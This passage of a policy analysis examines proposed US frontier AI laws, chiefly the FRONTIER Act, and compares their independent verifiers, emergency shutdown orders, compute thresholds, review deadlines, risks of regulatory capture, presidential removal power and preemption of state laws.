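The top tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue over three years. Companies in this tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm or nonprofit licensed by Commerce. The revenue test has the same weakness as the one in SB 53, because a developer that spent $30 billion on research but kept its best models for itself might never need a verifier.

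The verifier judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It can see unredacted records and talk to staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

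It can't block a release, and the bill doesn't require a company to follow the verifier's recommendations, though Commerce could write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still use their own cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release a high-risk model. That fairly describes the initial decision, since the government could step in only afterwards, unless it heard in time that something was badly wrong.

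The Commerce Secretary could step in by issuing a temporary emergency order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate. A longer order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

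This would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June, but not quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a temporary order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had made a final one, so Commerce could have ordered the same 19-day shutdown without a judge ever reviewing whether the evidence justified it.

The bill also defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. Read literally, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be years away, which would give a Secretary who wanted to stop a model a lot of discretion.

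In exchange, the bill would bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A letter like the one Anthropic received would be unenforceable if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. Officials might still get around the rule by giving another reason, such as espionage.

### A threshold that can only rise

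A flaw in the July text is that emergency orders apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Anthropic's December figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, so more of the strongest models would fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient. The Sanders-Casar threshold is ten times lower, and the new department would adjust it every year.

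The bill does better on incident reporting. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This would fill much of the gap Arnold and Llerena found in the state laws. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and developers wouldn't have to report a break-in by a model below the threshold.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill also leaves out the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. An employee could report an incident to Commerce confidentially, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing that employee. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive, because the bill's clause on state law doesn't mention them.

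On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting, add audits of recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement), and leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

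### If officials miss the deadline

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the review could be extended once, by 30 days. If the government hadn't finished by then, the developer could go ahead. American drug law had a similar default until 1962.

Approval by default is easier to defend for AI, because it limits the delay to about two months and competitors abroad may not be far behind. But it means that an understaffed agency would approve models it hadn't finished reviewing, and a president who disliked the law could choose not to hire enough reviewers. Suppose six developers each submitted a new model or a substantial update every two months. The NSA would have 36 reviews a year, with about three under way at any time, or about six if it always used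 the extension.

The Sanders-Casar bills have the opposite default. Developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Opponents in the Senate could extend the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary, and Congress could extend it by withholding money. Supporters who want a long pause may not mind. But a strict ban on modifying models would also stop a developer from retraining one already in use to fix a dangerous fault, so the ban would need an exception for repairs.

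The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules. Commerce would probably miss that deadline, because review and public comment alone usually take longer. The published safety frameworks would still be due after a year. But the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one able to take a client. Even if Commerce met its deadline and issued a licence the same day, these developers could wait about 18 months after the bill passed to hire a verifier. If Commerce never issued a licence, they would never have to hire one.

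There may be few organisations ready to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal law, arguing that neither the evaluation methods nor a system of certified assessors exists yet and that building them will take years.

### Spies, civil servants or a new department

Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has classified information about attackers and staff whose job is to break into networks. It may be the best-qualified body in the country to judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking.

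But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it could have its own use for a software flaw that a model discovers during a review. The logistics company would benefit from the review only if the NSA told the software's maker about the flaw. The bill also covers chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking. The NSA knows much less about those weapons than about hacking, so other agencies would have to supply most of that expertise.

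Civilian testers could publish more, and the government already has some at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. The draft that came before the FRONTIER Act would have put CAISI in charge, but the July bill doesn't mention CAISI and creates a new under secretary instead. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block releases. In September they disagreed mainly over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

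A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, in charge of overseeing frontier AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted that civil liberties groups and industry would both question putting approvals in an energy agency. The most useful part of the bill may be its timetable. The text published by the U.S. Senate gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on its test results, which would let Congress learn something about the tests before designing the agency.

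An existing agency could start sooner because it already has offices, lawyers and some staff. A new agency could focus only on AI, but Congress would first have to create, fund and staff it.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has compared the AI regulator he wants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors before they operate and stations permanent inspectors at each plant. Permanent inspectors would also make sense at AI companies, because the 2026 break-ins happened during work that nobody outside the companies could see.

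The comparison is weaker for licensing. Critics blame the commission's slow reviews for part of the high cost of nuclear power. It took almost four years to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the utility then spent more than a decade finishing them. A four-year review is short compared with the decades a reactor is meant to run, but it would be long for AI, since ChatGPT was new only four years ago. An AI agency could use inspectors as the commission does without adopting its slow reviews.

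### Who pays, and who ends up in control

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery if officials depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or need their money.

An industry-funded regulator is the proposal most exposed to this. In July Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and fines them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

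Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan that week. Under his plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models. AI companies would pay for the board, and the federal government would oversee it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who seldom agree, both praised the idea. At that point the White House chief of staff was reviewing the Treasury's plan and Trump hadn't yet looked at it. It was unclear what the tests would be or what the SEC would do.

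The best argument for this design is that a private body could pay AI researchers more than a federal agency could, and hire them faster. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and good researchers can earn several times that at a developer. Hassabis wants industry money partly to attract talent.

But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and hardly any of them provides much of its budget. A frontier AI regulator would have five to ten members. If six companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of the money. The companies would also know the examiners personally, and could agree on standards that suited them and made entry harder for newcomers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute has warned, according to Biometric Update, that the largest companies' agendas may shape federal AI policy. Altman and Musk's enthusiasm is consistent with that,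 though after the events of June they also had good reason to want any predictable system.

Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. The law requires drug companies to pay FDA fees, and they get no board seats in return. Congress could charge AI developers in the same way.

The FRONTIER Act makes little use of this option. Its fees would cover only the cost of registration, and the bill authorises no money for the new under secretary's office. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. That draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal scale. Unless Congress adds money later, the under secretary would have to write the rules, license the verifiers and review every incident report with whatever staff Commerce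 could spare.

Private verifiers can also be captured. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, welcomes the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might produce better tests, but it would also let a developer switch to a verifier that found fewer problems. The top tier would include so few developers that losing one as a client could ruin a verifier.

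The bill has some protection against this. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it has verified turn out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But the bill also shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, which removes one reason for them to be careful. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Having Commerce assign the verifiers would address the problem more directly.

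### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

A regulator can also be too responsive to the president. For most of the last century, Congress's usual remedy was a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Court has since moved far from that position. In *Seila Law* (2020), it ruled that Congress couldn't give the same protection to the single director of the consumer finance agency. In 2025 it let Trump remove members of several commissions while their lawsuits continued, and *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about his dismissal of an FTC commissioner, put the 1935 ruling in question. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, but an AI agency would be much more like the FTC. Anyone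 drafting an AI bill should therefore assume that the president can fire whoever runs the agency.

Most of the current designs don't try to prevent that. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, the director of the NSA or the head of a new department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote and could issue an emergency order over the under secretary's objections. The Secretary would also decide the outcome of the hearing on that order.

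The bill relies on procedure instead. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and eventually defend them before a judge. These requirements might deter the Secretary from issuing an order without evidence, but they would not stop the Secretary from leaving a dangerous model alone as a favour to its developer.

Anthropic's draft is the only one that gives the decision to someone the president can't fire, a federal judge who serves for life. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so involving a judge needn't be slow, but this judge would have to assess disputed technical evidence under great pressure. The draft also doesn't help the government if it suspects a danger it can't yet prove. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

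A body modelled on FINRA would have employees whom the president couldn't dismiss directly, but it would face a different legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't exercise that much government power without supervision. A private AI regulator would therefore probably need a government official to approve any order to stop a model, and the president could fire that official.

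### How preemption became the main dispute

People have argued more about preemption, or whether Congress should replace state laws with a federal one, than about any of these questions. Three states have passed frontier safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according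 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise on 4 June in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft and the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. States could still regulate how people use AI. But for three years they couldn't enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office wrote in an accompanying document that the bill would "federalize" the three frontier laws. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

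Dividing the work this way is sensible because a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so one state's rule on training affects the whole country, while an employer in Denver makes its hiring decisions in Denver. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

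The draft still divided opinion, and not along party lines. Two software industry groups supported it, but Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, criticised its preemption clause, and the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, said she would applaud serious federal rules but wouldn't accept limits on what states could do to protect workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

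Some of the opposition came from doubt about where development ends and deployment begins. California requires developers to publish a report before deploying a model. That could count as a rule about development, because the developer has to test the model first, or as a rule about deployment, which the draft left to the states. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) names Fiefia among them. His own frontier bill, which resembled California's, had died in the Utah Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

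The draft's writers then split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House science committee approved 11 of them by September, on subjects such as research and education. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

Its preemption clause is narrower but permanent. On catastrophic risk, states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate people and companies that use AI, protect children, and apply general laws such as those against fraud. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Colorado's notices and explanations for job applicants should survive because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

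The narrower wording is also unclear. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court might read "new" as leaving existing laws in place. And the clause applies to every AI developer, while the definition of catastrophic risk refers only to models above 10^26 operations. A court could bar states from requiring safety reports for models below that threshold, even though the federal law doesn't cover them, or it could let states regulate those models as they like. The ruling would affect some of the most capable models.

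Industry groups argue for one national standard because of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the association's own assumptions about productivity.

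The cost argument also better supports a different clause, one that would make state rules on use uniform. Three states' reporting rules are a minor expense for frontier developers, which have large legal departments. Differing rules on use are a bigger burden, because many employers, hospitals and landlords operate in several states. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would make the law uniform only for the few frontier developers. Keith reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, cited conflicting state laws on age verification as an example of the problem. The FRONTIER Act would leave those laws in place.

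Trahan's November summary proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it is more protective than the federal one. This would remove much of the states' opposition, but also much of the appeal for industry. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which isn't always simple. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and the FRONTIER Act's July text allow 72 hours. If courts compared the laws rule by rule, California would lose its 15-day limit but keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. If they compared each law as a whole, one strong provision might keep several weak ones in force, or one weak provision might cause the rest to be preempted.
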